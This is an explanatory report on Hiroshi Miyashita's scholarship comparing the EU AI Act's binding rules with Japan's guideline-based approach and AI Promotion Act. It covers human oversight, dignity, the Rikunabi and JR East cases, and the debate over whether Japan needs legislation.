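# Hiroshi Miyashita on the EU AI Act and Japan's Soft-Law Approach to AI

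## Miyashita and the two systems he compares

Hiroshi Miyashita is a Japanese legal scholar who specialises in privacy, constitutional law and EU data protection law. His recent work also covers artificial intelligence, which the EU and Japan govern very differently. The EU has the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a statute that imposes duties on companies and public bodies that build or use AI, with fines for violations. Japan relies on government guidelines for business and on the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which sets national policy and, as enacted, contains no penalties.

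Hard law consists of binding legal duties that an authority or a court can enforce. Soft law is guidance that influences conduct but is not legally enforceable.

### Career and writings

Miyashita is a professor in the Faculty of Policy Studies at Chuo University, according to his website. Japan's national database of research grants (NII's *Miyashita Hiroshi*) lists him as associate professor from 2014 to 2020 and as professor from 2021, so the profiles that still call him associate professor are out of date. Before Chuo, he worked in the Cabinet Office's personal information protection office and represented Japan at meetings of the OECD, APEC and the world's privacy commissioners, according to a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP's *Hiroshi Miyashita*). He has a doctorate in law from Hitotsubashi University and has been a visiting scholar at Harvard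 Law School, the Brussels Privacy Hub of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the University of Namur.

His main books, listed on Chuo University's page *MIYASHITA Hiroshi*, are about privacy rather than AI as such. They include *Restoring the Right to Privacy* (2015), a 2017 paperback on big data and the crisis of privacy, a 2018 volume on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and *The Right of Privacy* (2021). He also translated into Japanese the digital economy chapter of Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect*, a book on how EU rules spread beyond the EU. The page lists fewer works on AI, including a 2023 article on AI and personal information and joint work on "emotional AI", software that infers people's feelings. A 2025 book chapter covers the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR, and a separate paper covers human dignity.

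In *GDPR誕生日* ("The GDPR's Birthday"), a blog post for the regulation's anniversary, Miyashita (2026) describes himself as looking at EU law from outside and adding a comparison with American law. He calls the research behind the post an empirical study of EU statutes and judgments, not a normative argument. His descriptions of EU law are therefore not necessarily recommendations for Japan.

### What the AI Act requires

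The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal or none. The Commission considers most AI systems to pose little or no risk, and most of the law's requirements apply to the rest.

At the top stand nine prohibited practices. Eight of them have applied since February 2025:

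- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces

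The ninth, which took effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

High-risk systems, the next category, are lawful, but the people who supply and use them must meet conditions. One group is stand-alone systems in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and tools for border control or the courts. The other is AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, as filed with the Council of the EU, the Commission summarizes the conditions as requirements on data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

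Miyashita focuses on the human oversight condition, comparing the English text of Article 14 with the French, which has *contrôle humain*. He reads the English as describing a supervisor who watches over a system, and the French as describing a person who bears responsibility for what the system decides. He thinks the French expresses the idea better. He finds the same difference further down the article, where the English text lets the human "override" an output and the French has *remplacer*, to replace it. The difference affects how a compliant system should be designed, because a supervisor needs a dashboard and a stop button, while someone who answers for each decision needs enough time and information to make it.

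The third layer is transparency. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot makers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, and companies must label deepfakes. The labelling duty also covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

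General-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many tasks and that power chatbots and agents, have separate rules. Every provider must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples.

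### Enforcement and fines

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The Commission concedes that much depends on whether member states designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

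The highest fines are for breaking the Act's prohibitions. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, allows up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Breaches of the transparency rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The same limits apply to providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can fine them for intentional or negligent breaches and for failing to supply information it has requested. The rules on fines are more lenient for smaller companies.

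### What applies in December 2026

Much of this is in force, but the high-risk rules are not. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a larger package of changes to digital law. The legislators split off the AI part and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the original deadline, which it did by six days. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signature to 8 July 2026, publication as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to 24 July, and entry into force to 27 July.

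The timetable below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for all rules then in application |
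| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Stand-alone systems therefore gained sixteen months and AI in products gained twelve. The deadlines moved because many of the technical standards that companies need to show compliance did not yet exist. White & Case stress that the extension does little to reduce the work. The amendments did soften some duties. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it, and a narrower reading of "safety component" takes some productivity tools out of the high-risk class. But the amendments also added the ninth prohibition and widened the powers of the AI Office. In *AI Act* (2026), its announcement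 of the June vote, the European Parliament presented the changes as helping companies while leaving the main provisions and the risk-based approach intact. The text supports that description, though the duties postponed to the end of 2027 give no protection until then.

Miyashita discusses the fate of the Omnibus proposal in his blog post on "Uncertainty in Regulatory Design".

### The AI Guidelines for Business

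The Japanese government began with guidance, publishing version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, a month before the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval. The current version, 1.2, dates from March 2026. The guidelines address companies that develop AI, companies that provide it to others and companies that use it in their business. A single firm can belong to more than one of these groups.

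*EU AI Act の概要* ("Outline of the EU AI Act"), a May 2024 newsletter from the law firm City-Yuwa, compares the two texts. It reports that the guidelines ask each group to work on seven matters: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The AI Act also rests on seven principles, and six of them match Japan's in slightly different words: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. The EU adds social and environmental well-being, while Japan lists security separately.

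So the two governments want much the same conduct from a company, but the consequences of falling short differ. A business that ignores the Japanese guidelines breaks no law by doing so, and no regulator can fine it for that alone. The guidelines can still matter in practice, for instance when a customer writes them into a contract, but the duty then comes from the contract.

### The AI Promotion Act

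Japan's Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The most detailed English account is *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. It classifies the Act as a "fundamental law" (*kihonhō*), a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and the direction of national policy and leaves detailed rules for private parties to other instruments. Much of the text therefore deals with the state. The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the Prime Minister as chair and all other ministers, to draw up a Basic AI Plan. It also directs the government to fund research, share computing power and data, and train a workforce.

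Japan's soft-law approach is meant to promote growth. Private investment in AI in Japan lagged far behind that in the United States, China and Britain, and a 2024 government white paper had set the aim of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". The approach is based on what Japanese officials call agile governance, the theory that in a fast-moving field, rigid rules made in advance soon go out of date and get in the way of new products. The European postponement gives this theory limited support. The EU had fixed deadlines before the standards were ready, but it kept nearly all of its duties when it moved the dates.

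Article 7, one of three articles that bear on companies, covers businesses that develop, offer or use AI. It encourages them to use AI to become more efficient and to innovate, and it calls for them to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a reasonable-effort obligation common in Japanese legislation, and as the only direct obligation on the private sector. The Forum worked from a machine translation, so the exact wording calls for some caution, but the absence of a penalty does not depend on the translation.

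Article 13 has the government draw up guidelines in line with international standards, which gives soft law a statutory basis. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice.

Suppose that a company in Osaka sells software that ranks job applicants, and that rejected applicants complain that it marks down women. The government can look into the case under Article 16 and advise the company to change the software. If the company refuses, the government's powers under the Act run out. The Act as enacted provides for no fine, and it contains no list of forbidden practices on which a ban could rest. (A plan of 2026 would add penalties.)

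The remaining pressure on companies is publicity. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name a company publicly in a serious case, and argues that the damage to its reputation might strongly deter Japanese firms. This is plausible for a well-known company, but less so for a small supplier that sells to other businesses or a foreign firm with little presence in Japan. The Forum gives no example of the threat changing a company's conduct.

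The same software in Germany would count as high-risk because it sorts job applicants, but the company would not have to meet the high-risk conditions until 2 December 2027. Until then, its German customers would have to look to other law, including the GDPR, which gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. Once the conditions apply, a German authority will be able to enforce them, while under the Japanese Act as enacted the government can only repeat its advice.

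### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Calling the EU's approach "hard law" and Japan's "soft law" conflates whether a rule is binding with whether it is a general law on AI or a law for a particular field, such as personal data, copyright or competition. Field-specific laws like these apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

Japan's AI Promotion Act is formally a statute and gives the government real tasks, but for companies it works much like guidance. South Korea's AI Framework Act is also a general AI law that promotes the industry, but it imposes duties on "high-impact" systems and allows small fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). The EU also uses soft law. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the AI Act's transparency duties, and the Commission publishes guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. However, a company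 that declines to sign the code must still obey the AI Act.

Japan looks much less permissive on the second matter. 藤井, 角田 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Nishimura & Asahi, matched the main risks of AI to existing statutes in *AIのリスクと国内法令の適用関係* ("AI Risks and the Application of Domestic Law"). The risks included copyright, privacy, misinformation and competition. They concluded that AI in Japan was already regulated to a degree, but noted a widespread view that new measures were needed.

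The most important of these statutes for Miyashita's field is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). It applies to companies in every industry, so a firm that feeds customer records into an AI model must comply with it. On 7 April 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to amend it. The bill does not mention generative AI by name, but 渡邉, 越田 and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI* ("The APPI Amendment Bill and Generative AI"), expect it to affect the collection of training data, the development and fine-tuning of models, outsourcing and services for children. They consider the provisions on using personal data to produce statistics and similar results the most important.

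Companies in Japan are therefore not free to do as they like with AI, but Japan has no general AI law with duties that an authority can enforce against them. A law for a particular field applies to AI only when the facts fall within that field. The APPI, for example, applies to a chatbot that processes personal data, but data protection law is poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that passes itself off as human without using such data. The European Commission defends the AI Act by pointing to gaps in existing laws. It argues that these laws give some protection, but that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so cannot tell whether they were treated unfairly.

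## Human dignity and where Miyashita sees the EU and Japan agree or differ

Miyashita was comparing European and Japanese thinking about data before either side had a law on AI. In *Human-centric Data Protection Laws and Policies*, which appeared online in October 2020, Miyashita (2020) asks whether countries with different laws can share one philosophy of data protection. The European Commission proposed the AI Act later, in April 2021. His European starting point is Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members. The paper therefore compares the foundations of data protection, and applying its argument to the AI laws requires a further step.

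### The Rikunabi case

The paper's Japanese example is a 2019 scandal involving Rikunabi, a large recruitment site used by students. Big Japanese employers hire graduates once a year and make offers months before the students finish, so every refusal leaves a place to fill. The site's operator predicted how likely students were to turn an offer down. According to Harnowo's overview of Japanese data law, the operator used website cookies and other user information without consent to make these predictions, and sold the results to various companies for up to ¥5 million.

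Japan's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, issued formal recommendations to the operator in August and December 2019. It imposed no fine because the APPI gave it no power to do so. Parliament amended the APPI in June 2020, with effect from 1 April 2022. Harnowo attributes the amendment to the Rikunabi scandal and a series of damaging data breaches. The law was also due for one of its three-yearly reviews.

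The cookies exposed a gap in the law. NII Today's *個人情報からプライバシーへ* (2021) ("From Personal Information to Privacy") describes how data that are not personal information for the sender can become personal once the recipient matches them with its own records. A cookie number means little by itself, but an employer that has linked the same number to a job application knows whose browsing it is looking at. Since 2022, a sender that expects the recipient to make such a match must first confirm that the individual has consented.

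### What dignity would add

Convention 108+ mentions human dignity in its preamble but does not define it. The treaty's explanatory report links dignity to safeguards that keep people from becoming mere objects of data processing. Miyashita reads the principle as forbidding treating individuals as instruments and requiring that the human be at the centre of the data processing cycle. He thinks it targets the processing of personal data in massive volumes, the sorting of individuals and the standardising of personality.

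The Rikunabi service fits that description closely. It turned students' browsing into a tool for planning employers' hiring, without the students' consent. But treating students as a tool and failing to get their consent are separate wrongs. If every student had ticked a box agreeing to the sale, that might well have satisfied a rule based on consent. The sale could still have violated a rule based on dignity, since a jobseeker who needs the site can hardly refuse, and the service would still have presented each student to employers as a probability. Dignity is difficult to apply here, however, because every employer sorts applicants somehow, and a regulator cannot tell from the word "dignity" which kinds of sorting go too far.

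Japanese data protection law has no equivalent concept, according to Miyashita. His summary of a 2014–2017 research project, on Chuo University's page, suggests why. He traces American privacy law to individual liberty and European privacy law to dignity, while the Japanese right grew from the ideal of "respect" for the individual. Article 13 of the Japanese Constitution says that the people shall be respected as individuals, while "dignity" appears in Article 24(2), which deals with marriage and the family. On his website, Miyashita says he is researching the difference between the two words, since either could supply a philosophical basis for privacy. The APPI is closer to Article 13 because it calls for careful handling of personal information out of respect for the individual's personality.

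The Japanese legal tradition does have a word for dignity, but Miyashita claims only that data protection law does not use it as a principle. Whether this difference matters in practice depends on what "respect" requires. The two traditions are close if respecting people as individuals rules out treating them as raw material, but if it mostly means respecting their choices, the student who ticked the box is left unprotected.

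### Social norms and a universal philosophy

Miyashita points to social norms in place of the missing legal concept. He writes that these norms are why recent AI guidelines in Japan support the human-centric approach. He cannot have meant the AI Guidelines for Business, which came out three and a half years later.

Miyashita has long been interested in the social roots of privacy. In *Changing Privacy and Data Protection in Japan* (2009), he asked why privacy takes such diverse forms if it is a universal human need. He wrote that each country's privacy laws aim to reflect the practices and values of its culture, and he devoted part of the article to privacy in a communitarian society, one that emphasizes the group.

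The Rikunabi case fits awkwardly with the argument that Japan's norms support a human-centred approach. The operator built its predictions and sold them to companies despite the norms that were supposed to support such an approach. The reaction fits the argument better, because a sale that many people had not known about became a national scandal and helped to change the law. On this evidence, the norms gave people grounds to complain afterwards but did not protect the students beforehand.

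Miyashita gives a qualified yes to the paper's main question. He considers the basic idea of the relationship between humans and machines universal "even if the laws are local", and he thinks it can bridge different legal regimes. He sees universal value in Convention 108+ because of its commitment to human dignity. In a 2017 to 2019 project, which Chuo University also summarises, he similarly found that the United States and Europe start from different values but share a certain consensus on a "human-centric" ideal that regards the human as a subject and data as an object.

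That is a fairly thin consensus. Few governments would deny that people matter more than data, and a country could accept that and still allow almost any particular use of personal information. Lawyers from different systems can use the idea as a shared standard for criticising a practice like Rikunabi's, but it does not settle how the law should respond.

### His writing on the AI Act

Miyashita's later work on AI shifts its focus from the person whose data a system processes to the person accountable for the system. On 19 November 2025, he gave a talk called "Human Condition in Digital Constitutionalism" at a joint seminar with a French scholar. Digital constitutionalism is legal research on how constitutional values apply to platforms and algorithms. His 2025 book chapter on the AI Act and the GDPR also discusses the meaning of human control.

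In the blog post of 25 May 2026, Miyashita finds the same element, human involvement, in three EU laws. The GDPR includes a right to human intervention, the AI Act makes human oversight a condition, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires platforms to explain in their terms of use how they moderate content, including any human review.

To explain why the overseer has to be human, Miyashita turns to the philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt distinguished labour, work and action. Action takes place among other people, so nobody can fully predict its results or undo them. She proposed forgiveness as the remedy for irreversibility and promises as the remedy for unpredictability. Both require someone to whom an act can be attributed. Miyashita argues that AI systems structurally lack the capacity to be held answerable in this way, so putting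 a human at the end of the chain of responsibility is more than a drafting choice. He therefore prefers the French wording of Article 14. He associates the English "oversight" with Arendt's *homo faber*, the maker who uses tools, and the French *contrôle humain* with the person who acts and answers for the act.

The argument explains why a machine cannot bear responsibility, but it is less helpful on which human should. In the Rikunabi case, the candidates include the engineer who built the model, the manager who sold the scores and the recruiter who read them, and each could blame the other two. Holding the recruiter responsible would not necessarily protect the student, who may never learn that there was a score. The 2020 paper focuses on the student and the 2026 post mostly on the recruiter, and a full account of human-centred AI would need to cover both.

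The post's outside comparison is with the United States. Miyashita describes a debate there about whether source code and system outputs are the expression of human developers, or whether the people who receive the outputs have their own free speech rights. The post does not mention the AI Promotion Act or the AI Guidelines for Business, and the 2020 paper predates both.

Miyashita's texts support a comparison of the EU and Japan at the level of principle. He sees them agreeing on the human-centred aim, the relationship between humans and machines, and the value of an international text such as Convention 108+. In his view, they differ in the underlying legal concept (dignity in Europe, respect in Japan) and in the local character of their laws. He mentions individual rights in his account of the GDPR but gives no Japanese counterpart. Chuo University lists a 2016 chapter by him, "A tale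 of two privacies: Enforcing privacy with hard power and soft power in Japan", which suggests a long-standing interest in enforcement.

The law firm CMS finds the same agreement in the AI laws themselves. It considers the principles in Article 3 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, which include transparency and human-centric safety, very close to those behind the EU AI Act.

### Adequacy as evidence of convergence

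The best-documented case of the two systems converging is the 2019 adequacy arrangement, under which the EU and Japan each recognised the other's protection of personal data. Miyashita studied it in a project from 2017 to 2020. According to his summary on Chuo University's page, he examined whether Japanese law ensures protection equivalent to the GDPR's, and the lessons that EU institutions drew about the Japanese regime. He also contributed a chapter on the mutual decision to a 2020 book on EU–Japan relations.

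Officials on both sides describe continuing convergence. *EU and Japan conclude first review of their bilateral mutual adequacy arrangement*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) on the 2023 review, calls the two data protection systems "even closer" than before and commits both sides to promoting a human-centric digital economy. The arrangement covers only private-sector transfers, according to MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025). By September 2025 the two sides had concluded talks on adding academia and research and were still discussing the public sector.

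The European Commission's January 2019 adequacy decision is good evidence that Japan and the EU can bring their laws closer together, though the laws it concerns, the APPI and the GDPR, are both binding. To obtain the decision, Japan adopted supplementary rules, enforceable by its regulator, for personal data that arrive from the EU. Shared values may have made the negotiations easier, but the EU also wanted enforceable protection. Equivalence does not require identical rights, and the Rikunabi scandal broke later in the same year as the decision.

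### The Rikunabi facts under both systems

The following comparison is this report's own illustration, because Miyashita does not apply the current AI rules to the Rikunabi case. It assumes the same service operating today, in which a recruitment site combines browsing records with user information, predicts how likely each student is to decline a job offer, and sells the scores to employers.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for recruitment includes systems that evaluate candidates. Deciding how many offers to make and which candidates to pursue is part of recruitment, so the site would have a weak defence if it argued that its tool only forecasts what people will do after an offer and doesn't select anyone. Rikunabi's operator made a similar point in 2019, when it said its clients had agreed not to use the scores to accept or reject applicants.

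The site might next rely on the exception for systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Such systems escape the high-risk class, but the exception is never available to a system that profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which 生貝 (2021), in *EUのプロファイリング規制に関わるGDPR＋αルールの方向性* ("Directions for EU Rules on Profiling: GDPR Plus Alpha"), sets out as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as analysing or predicting work performance, preferences, interests, reliability or behaviour. A forecast that a named student will refuse a job predicts behaviour, so the tool would be high-risk, although the EU has postponed the duties that follow.

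The student's own claims come mainly from the GDPR. The IAPP describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation that is also concerned with individual rights, while the GDPR directly enshrines rights over personal data. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, on a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. This largely prevents a site that only sells scores from arguing that the right to human intervention does not apply to it because it decides nothing. A student would still have to show that employers drew strongly on the score, which is hard to prove from outside.

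In Japan, the service would fall short of the AI Guidelines for Business, but the student could not enforce them, and under the AI Promotion Act the government could only advise the site. The APPI is enforceable, and in principle it requires a company to get a person's consent before giving their personal data to a third party, as The In-House Lawyer explains. The rule on matched data now covers the cookie route. A vague privacy policy would not help the site. Harnowo quotes the lawyer Tomoko Fuminaga, who says that a company fails to meet the amended law's requirements if people cannot reasonably predict from the stated purpose how it will handle their information. Selling the scores without consent would very probably be unlawful in both the EU and Japan.

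What the student can do about it differs considerably.

| What a student might seek | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the score's role in a decision | A right under the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply | The guidelines recommend transparency; the APPI has no equivalent right |
| Review by a human | A GDPR right, if the employer drew strongly on the score | The APPI has no equivalent right |
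| An end to the use of the data | GDPR rights to object and to erasure | An APPI request, for instance if the company obtained the data improperly or puts the person's rights at risk |
| Compensation | The GDPR gives an express right, including for non-material harm | A claim under general tort law |

The first row has a weakness on the EU side. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision. An employer that buys a finished list of scores can argue that it never used the system, while the site that sold the list can argue that it never took a decision.

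Enforcement by the regulator has also differed. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) ("Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 APPI Amendment"), Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, says that foreign observers describe Japanese law as having no teeth. The regulator could issue an ordinary order under the APPI only if a company had ignored a recommendation without good reason and a serious infringement of someone's rights was imminent, so it issued very few. It issued one emergency order, which needs no prior recommendation, in twenty years.

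Legislation is now narrowing the gap. The bill to amend the APPI passed on 10 July 2026. According to 渡邉 (2026), *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* ("Promulgation of the 2026 APPI Amendment"), it was promulgated on 17 July, and some of its penal provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The amendment lets the regulator issue an order even where serious harm to a person's rights is only possible, and it introduces financial penalties called surcharges.

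In a second Rikunabi case, the amendment would therefore strengthen the regulator more than it would help the students. BUSINESS LAWYERS describes the surcharge as limited and reports Uga's regret that the amendment left out collective actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many people. In the EU, qualified organisations can already bring such actions over breaches of the GDPR. They matter in a case like Rikunabi, where a single student's loss may be too small, or too hard to prove, to be worth a lawsuit.

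## Whether Japan needs binding rules on AI

Miyashita's clearest known call for a prohibition in this area is about cameras at railway stations. In July 2021 East Japan Railway (JR East) announced a network of 8,359 security cameras at 110 major stations and at power substations, as a safety measure for the Tokyo Olympics. It did not reveal that facial recognition software would pick out former convicts and parolees who had once been suspected of plotting terrorist acts at stations, as Asahi Shimbun reporters Takashi Ogawa and Yasukazu Akada (2021) described in September. The cameras would have followed them, and staff could have questioned them and checked their belongings. JR East suspended the plan after another newspaper exposed it on 21 September, before the company had entered any ex-convict's photograph. An official explained that there was no social consensus yet.

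Commenting on the suspension, Miyashita said a private company such as JR East "should never be allowed" to register and use the facial data of people who have served prison terms. Japan Today later ran the remark as its quote of the day, crediting the Asahi Shimbun.

The remark covers only one use of AI by a railway. It leaves open whether the police may use AI in the same way. It also does not specify a law, although the word "never" fits an enforceable rule better than guidance. A ban could come from a new AI statute, an amendment to the APPI, or a stricter reading of the APPI as it stood. The APPI already treats a criminal record as sensitive information, which a company generally needs consent to collect, with exceptions such as protecting life when consent is hard to get. Someone who thinks the plan was wrong could therefore believe either that Japan needed a new law or that the regulator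 should have applied the APPI firmly.

Miyashita is not known to have commented on whether Japan needs a general AI law, on the AI Promotion Act, or on the 2026 proposals to amend it. His most closely related statements are below.

| Date | What he said | Law he was discussing | Does it call for new rules in Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Human dignity can support a shared philosophy of data protection | Convention 108+ and Japanese data protection law | No |
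| September 2021 | Private companies should never register and use ex-prisoners' faces | None named | For one use, without saying which law should contain the rule |
| May 2026 | The French text of Article 14 expresses human responsibility better than the English | AI Act | No |

Miyashita makes no recommendation in his May 2026 post, though it would have been a natural place for one. He notes that scholars of digital constitutionalism have written a good deal about setting the rule of law against the "rule of algorithms", but most of that work, unlike his, is normative.

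### The argument for legislation

The usual case for binding rules runs as follows.

1. Guidelines restrain only the companies that choose to follow them.
2. The people whom AI harms did not make that choice.
3. Existing laws leave gaps, so some of those people have no protection.
4. Japan therefore needs legislation.

Miyashita has not made this whole argument. He has asserted parts of the third and fourth steps, but in a narrower form than the argument requires.

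Miyashita has not said that guidelines fail. His 2020 paper mentions Japan's AI guidelines only as supporting a human-centric approach. The claim that guidelines restrain only companies willing to follow them is legally correct, but the usual objection is that most Japanese companies are willing. Lawyers also advise companies to follow them. In an August 2026 newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, One Asia Lawyers Group calls it a mistake to conclude that companies need not do anything because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties. The firm tells clients that the practical rules are in the AI Guidelines for Business and in a guideline that the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted in December 2025 under Article 13 of the Act.

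Both sides can cite JR East. Bad publicity was enough to stop the company, without a court or regulator forcing it. But the publicity depended on a newspaper finding out what JR East had kept quiet, more than two months after the cameras were announced. The company also only suspended the plan, for a reason that would no longer apply if public opinion shifted. The case shows that informal pressure can work quickly on a large, well-known firm once the facts are public. It is poor evidence that such pressure works on conduct nobody has heard of, which is where a duty to report to the government would help most.

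The second step, about choice, is hardest to deny for facial recognition in railway stations. To find one face on a watchlist, the software has to examine the face of everyone who walks past, and commuters can't easily travel another way. Miyashita's principle that people must not become instruments of data processing also supports this step, but he has not used it to argue for AI legislation. A critic can reply that people bear many risks they never agreed to, from traffic to pollution, and that tort law already lets them sue whoever injures them. The critic can add that many users of AI, such as chatbot customers, did choose it.

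The tort reply assumes that injured people know about the injury, but a jobseeker who never learns of a score will not sue over it. Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, raised this problem in a presentation to the Cabinet Office in August 2024. He listed among the risks of AI that its use may damage values such as respect for the individual without anyone noticing. This step in the argument is therefore stronger if it concerns knowledge as much as choice, and that version supports duties to disclose and report more directly than it supports bans.

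Miyashita has identified a gap in Japanese data protection law, which lacks a principle equivalent to human dignity. This does not by itself show that any particular harm goes without a remedy. Other gaps are more concrete. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), current Japanese law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible if an AI agent makes a purchase its user did not intend or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Japan's sectoral business laws also leave the development and testing of models without rules, because they mostly regulate activity close to the point of use.

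The most serious objection to the fourth step is that such gaps can be filled without a general AI law. In 2024 Shishido argued against treating hard and soft law as alternatives and pointed to the limits of an "AI act" approach. He thought that a general statute would almost inevitably regulate too much or too little while AI was not yet widely used and its problems were still coming to light. Lawmakers could instead add AI rules to the existing framework in each field. They should consider concrete risk scenarios, then divide the duties among developers, providers and users.

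The 2026 amendment of the APPI is an example of that method, and 渡邉 and colleagues say it includes new provisions on biometric data. For someone who shares Miyashita's objection to the JR East plan, those provisions may matter more than anything in an AI statute. The amendment also shows that binding law is not always stricter. 渡邉 describes its basic idea as opening the entrance while strengthening the exit, meaning that companies get more room to use data, notably for statistics, in exchange for stricter enforcement against misuse. MLex's *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill* reports that opposition lawmakers warned the looser statistical rules could undermine privacy. People whose data companies may now use without asking are worse off in that respect, however enforceable the rest of the statute is.

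Another objection to binding rules is economic. The AI Promotion Act was partly a response to weak investment, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Stanford University's 2024 AI Index ranked Japan twelfth for private investment in AI. The low ranking does not show that regulation held investment back, since Japan had almost no AI-specific regulation at the time. Still, a small company could reasonably worry about new costs if it cannot tell whether a vaguely worded duty applies to it.

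Despite these objections, there is still a case for binding rules where someone can identify a harm, show that existing law does not cover it and name the party able to prevent it. Private facial recognition and liability for AI agents might meet these conditions. The argument does not establish that Japan needs a counterpart to the whole AI Act.

### Yoshinaga, Shimpo and Ogawa

Other Japanese scholars have addressed the choice between guidance and legislation more directly than Miyashita. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who works on technology law at Keio University and Georgetown University, is associated with defending Japan's present mix of the two. Yoshinaga (2024), in *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation*, called the EU law the world's first comprehensive and direct regulation of AI. The word "direct" matters because Japan already regulates AI indirectly.

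The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, gives a fuller account of the mixed approach in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, which objects that outsiders have sometimes mistaken Japan's system for "hands-off" regulation. It also stresses Japan's diplomatic record. As host of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI while leaving each country free to regulate in its own way. This is a fair answer to the charge that Japan has done nothing, but a weaker one to someone with a grievance, because international principles for developers give that person nothing to enforce.

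Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, goes further towards legislation by proposing a statutory conformity assessment scheme. Conformity assessment means checking a product against fixed requirements, as governments already do for medical devices and electrical goods. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. This has the advantage of checking systems before anyone is harmed, whereas under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act the government studies infringements that have already happened. But assessors need technical standards to check against, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules because its standards were not finished. A Japanese scheme would be delayed too unless it borrowed standards from abroad.

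Ryo Ogawa, a lecturer in law at Kokugakuin University, studied the views of Japanese businesses and citizens to help decide which form of AI regulation suits Japan. For *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* ("Prospects for AI Regulation in Light of a Study of Japanese Businesses' and Citizens' Views"), Ogawa (2024) interviewed businesses about what they consider, and how they decide, when they develop or provide AI systems. Ogawa also used group interviews and a survey to learn what matters to citizens when they use AI or accept its use. The views of the two groups overlapped a good deal. In particular, both broadly accepted a risk-based approach.

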